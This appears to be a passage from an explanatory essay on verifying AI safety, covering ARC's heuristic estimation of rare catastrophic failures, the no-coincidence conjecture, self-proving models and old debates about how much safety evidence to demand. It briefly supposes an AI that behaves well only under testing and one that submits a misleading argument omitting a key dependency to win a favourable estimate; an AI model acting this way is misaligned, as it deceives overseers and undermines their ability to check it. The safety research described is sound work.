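The same multiplication also gives a probability of 100% that infinitely many primes x are followed by another prime, x + 1. In fact, 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The calculation accounted for chance but not for an unnoticed connection between the two numbers. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat these conclusions as open to revision, unlike those of a correct proof in a sound system.

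A heuristic argument of this kind can still be better evidence than a long list of confirmed cases. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya suggested that, for every n above 1, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The pattern holds for the first 900 million numbers but fails at 906,150,257. An argument that treats each number as a fair coin flip predicts such a failure, because in a long enough series of flips heads and tails will each be ahead at some point. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that odd and even cases cancel out almost as well as coin flips do, and Alpöge's proof of it, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, has since confirmed that part of the argument.

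### Estimating rare failures from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to use such arguments to estimate how often a neural network would do something catastrophic. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a numerical example, which we can apply to a hospital pump. Suppose the AI orders a lethal dose only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the AI orders a lethal dose for one input in 10<sup>18</sup>. Testers would need to run the whole system on about 10<sup>18</sup> random inputs to see this happen once, but if they understood its structure, they could estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million.

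Suppose someone then discovers that all three conditions have the same cause, a misplaced decimal point in the patient's records. They therefore always occur together, and the estimate rises to one in a million. With a billion patients, the expected number of lethal doses rises from one billionth to 1,000. The arithmetic was correct both times, but the first estimate was based on the false assumption that the conditions were independent.

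ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has 2<sup>30</sup> possible inputs, about a billion, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would count only those 100 inputs and put the average at 100 divided by 2<sup>30</sup>, or about one ten-millionth, until someone explained why the network outputs 1. This is a sensible precaution against a network that behaves well only in tests, because 100 good answers are then weak evidence about the rest, though it looks perverse for an ordinary network.

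Christiano and colleagues want a program, a *heuristic estimator*, that would do for these arguments what a proof checker does for proofs. A proof checker gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid proof or disproof. The estimator would always give a best guess, and would revise it as people submitted more arguments. Its estimates should also agree with whatever has been proved, stay the same when an argument is irrelevant, and treat probabilities consistently. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all their requirements. Simply taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that proofs haven't ruled out, for example, can give inconsistent probabilities. If nobody can prove anything about two unknown bits, each of their four combinations gets a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2 instead of 1.

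Another important weakness of heuristic arguments, compared with proofs, is that they depend on the author's honesty. An AI that wanted a favourable estimate could submit the argument about three independent conditions without mentioning the decimal point. Every step would be reasonable, so someone else would have to look for the missing connection.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's approach requires that surprising behaviour has an explanation. Timothy Gowers proposed a similar principle, that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect to find a reason.

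The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. Take a circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each would have about a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 should do so. The probability that none did would be around 10<sup>−445</sup>. Yet for some circuits none do, and the explanation can be obvious. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

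The conjecture is that a single fast checker exists with two features.

- For every circuit that has this surprising property, there is a fairly short explanation that the checker accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, the checker accepts no explanation at all.

The checker may accept a few circuits that lack the property, so its explanations are weaker than proofs. If it had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most experts believe is false. They doubt that every circuit with the property has a short proof, just as they doubt it for safe neural networks. The conjecture requires less than certainty, in the hope that every circuit with the property has a short explanation.

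ARC suspects that ZFC can neither prove nor refute the conjecture if it is true, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. If this guess is right and the conjecture is true, this basis for trusting unproved claims is itself unprovable in ZFC. ARC could still find a particular checker that seems to work. ARC said that a refutation might make it doubt that neural networks are explainable in its sense.

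### Results so far

In 2025 ARC set out to estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. It began with simpler problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

The first published result for neural networks followed in 2026, in Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. It covered MLPs with random weights, which are simple networks made of successive layers of neurons. Without running the network, the method starts with statistics about the inputs, such as their averages and how they vary together, and works out approximate statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer than sampling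 because the researchers had not optimised their code.

The method did even better on rare events. Sampling with a million runs is almost useless for an event that happens once in 100 million runs. With about the same amount of arithmetic, the new method sometimes estimated such probabilities with an error below 30%.

But a network with random weights has not learned anything. Training creates more complicated relationships between neurons, and the method would have to track the important ones. ARC hopes to supply it with "advice", a description of the network's structure that grows as training proceeds. ARC wants to follow the training because studying the finished network may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that reading its code teaches you nothing more than running it would. ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand even one substantial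 example of how to find and use structure in this way. They would also still face the specification problem, because they would need a good description of the inputs that real users send and a mathematical definition of a good outcome.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes that he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding explanations for neural networks is about as easy as training them. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers unnecessary. Heuristic arguments are therefore worth funding as research, but they are not yet grounds for trusting any particular AI system.

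### Proofs of single answers

Another approach requires the AI to prove each answer instead of trying to predict what the AI will do. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues developed it in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They trained a small language model to find the largest number that divides two given numbers, and to prove to a fixed verifier that its answer was right.

Suppose the AI is asked for the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. It answers 53 and gives the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as proof. The verifier checks the subtraction and confirms that 53 divides both numbers. These checks are enough because any number that divides both also divides their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. In training, the AI either imitated proofs that the verifier had accepted or received a reward whenever the verifier accepted one of its own.

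Some proofs take the form of a conversation. Suppose Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Bob holds them behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, Alice could only guess, and her chance of answering correctly 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, and such proofs can establish some claims for which nobody knows a short written proof.

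The approach gives two guarantees of different strength. No AI, however capable or hostile, can get a false answer past a sound verifier on any question, except with a tiny probability in the interactive case. But the model itself is guaranteed to prove its answers only for most questions of the kind it trained on. It may fail to prove a true answer, in which case people lose a useful answer but come to no harm.

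A proof that one answer is correct doesn't show that the next one will be. It also requires a precise definition of a correct answer, which exists for division but not for advice on how to treat a depressed patient. And a correct answer can still be dangerous, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent. But a filter that releases only the answers the verifier accepts will provably never release a wrong one. This proof covers the entire system, though it establishes a much narrower property than friendliness.

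Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day later extended the idea to questions with no handwritten verifier. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), they trained the verifier as well, and tried the approach on checking computer code. This covers more kinds of question, but there is no proof that the trained verifier is sound, and a more capable AI may find false answers that the verifier accepts. As before, the evidence that the verifier usually works comes from tests.

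### How much evidence to demand

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky described his early plans for advanced AI. In 2002 he concluded that they would have been fatal if they had worked, and that only one rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." Being more careful than rival projects would not have been enough, because even the most careful project can be unsafe.

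Shane Legg objected in the comments. He expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would finish too late to matter. He also thought that anyone who worked on friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Legg wanted to make the first powerful system as safe as possible, even if that only reduced the chance of it killing everyone from almost certain to probable. In 2009 he proposed an organisation that would fund several promising teams, develop general safety ideas in the background, and concentrate on the safety of whichever design began to succeed.

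Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Yudkowsky's rule did not require certainty. In his view, a plan known to have a 1% chance of success counts as a poor design for Friendly AI, but people should use it if the alternative is a 99.9% chance of disaster. Its supporters must have good reason to believe the 1% estimate, however, and "it might work" is not enough.

The argument returned in 2013, when Sotala and a co-author discussed the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*. They preferred a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. Multiplying these figures gives a 16% chance of a good outcome for the imperfect approach and 10% for the perfect one. They added that a proof of friendliness might be wrong, so even a "proven" design would need other safeguards.

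Yudkowsky answered that he was not aiming for "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". He objected to the figure of 40%, because small risks add up over many self-modifications and a design that seems 40% safe may be almost certain to fail. On the same figures, the imperfect approach is better only if its real level of safety is above 25%. The two sides could agree on the arithmetic and still choose differently, because they disagree about how safe the imperfect approach really is.

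That disagreement depends partly on how fast AI improves itself. Sotala accepts that imperfect safeguards may be useless if the first general AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. If progress is gradual, the safeguards may hold long enough for people to find and fix problems. Yudkowsky accepts safeguards such as alarms that detect a dangerous plan, but only as a fallback. When an alarm goes off, he wants developers to abandon the whole approach, but he expects most to patch the problem and carry on.

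Legg and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether researchers can add safety late in development. Legg's plan assumes that they can make a promising design much safer once it starts to work. In a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to an arbitrary project that was about to succeed. He thought its developers would need to have been very concerned about safety from the beginning.

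Goertzel and Pitt, by contrast, assumed that nobody can guarantee the behaviour of beings far more intelligent than people, so a guarantee would never come. They also expected bans on AI research to fail because some countries would ignore them. So they looked for ways to make friendliness significantly more likely than not. These include teaching AI systems ethics through long interaction with people, keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow and closely supervised, and developing theory and working systems together. They also wanted advanced AI to be built sooner, before more powerful technology made it easy for careless groups to build it by brute force.

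Legg was right that highly capable AI would arrive before a proof of friendliness, but this does not show that his approach is safe enough. In 2026 Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and warned that developers might also fail by applying workable methods badly.

Competition makes such risks easier to justify. A developer whose system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe can argue that launching it is better than leaving the field to a rival whose system has a 50% chance. Carl Shulman, another commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, thought such arguments can be valid but go wrong when people apply them with bias. Every developer can believe that its own system is safer. If five of them launch for this reason, and each system carries an independent 10% risk, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is only about 59%.
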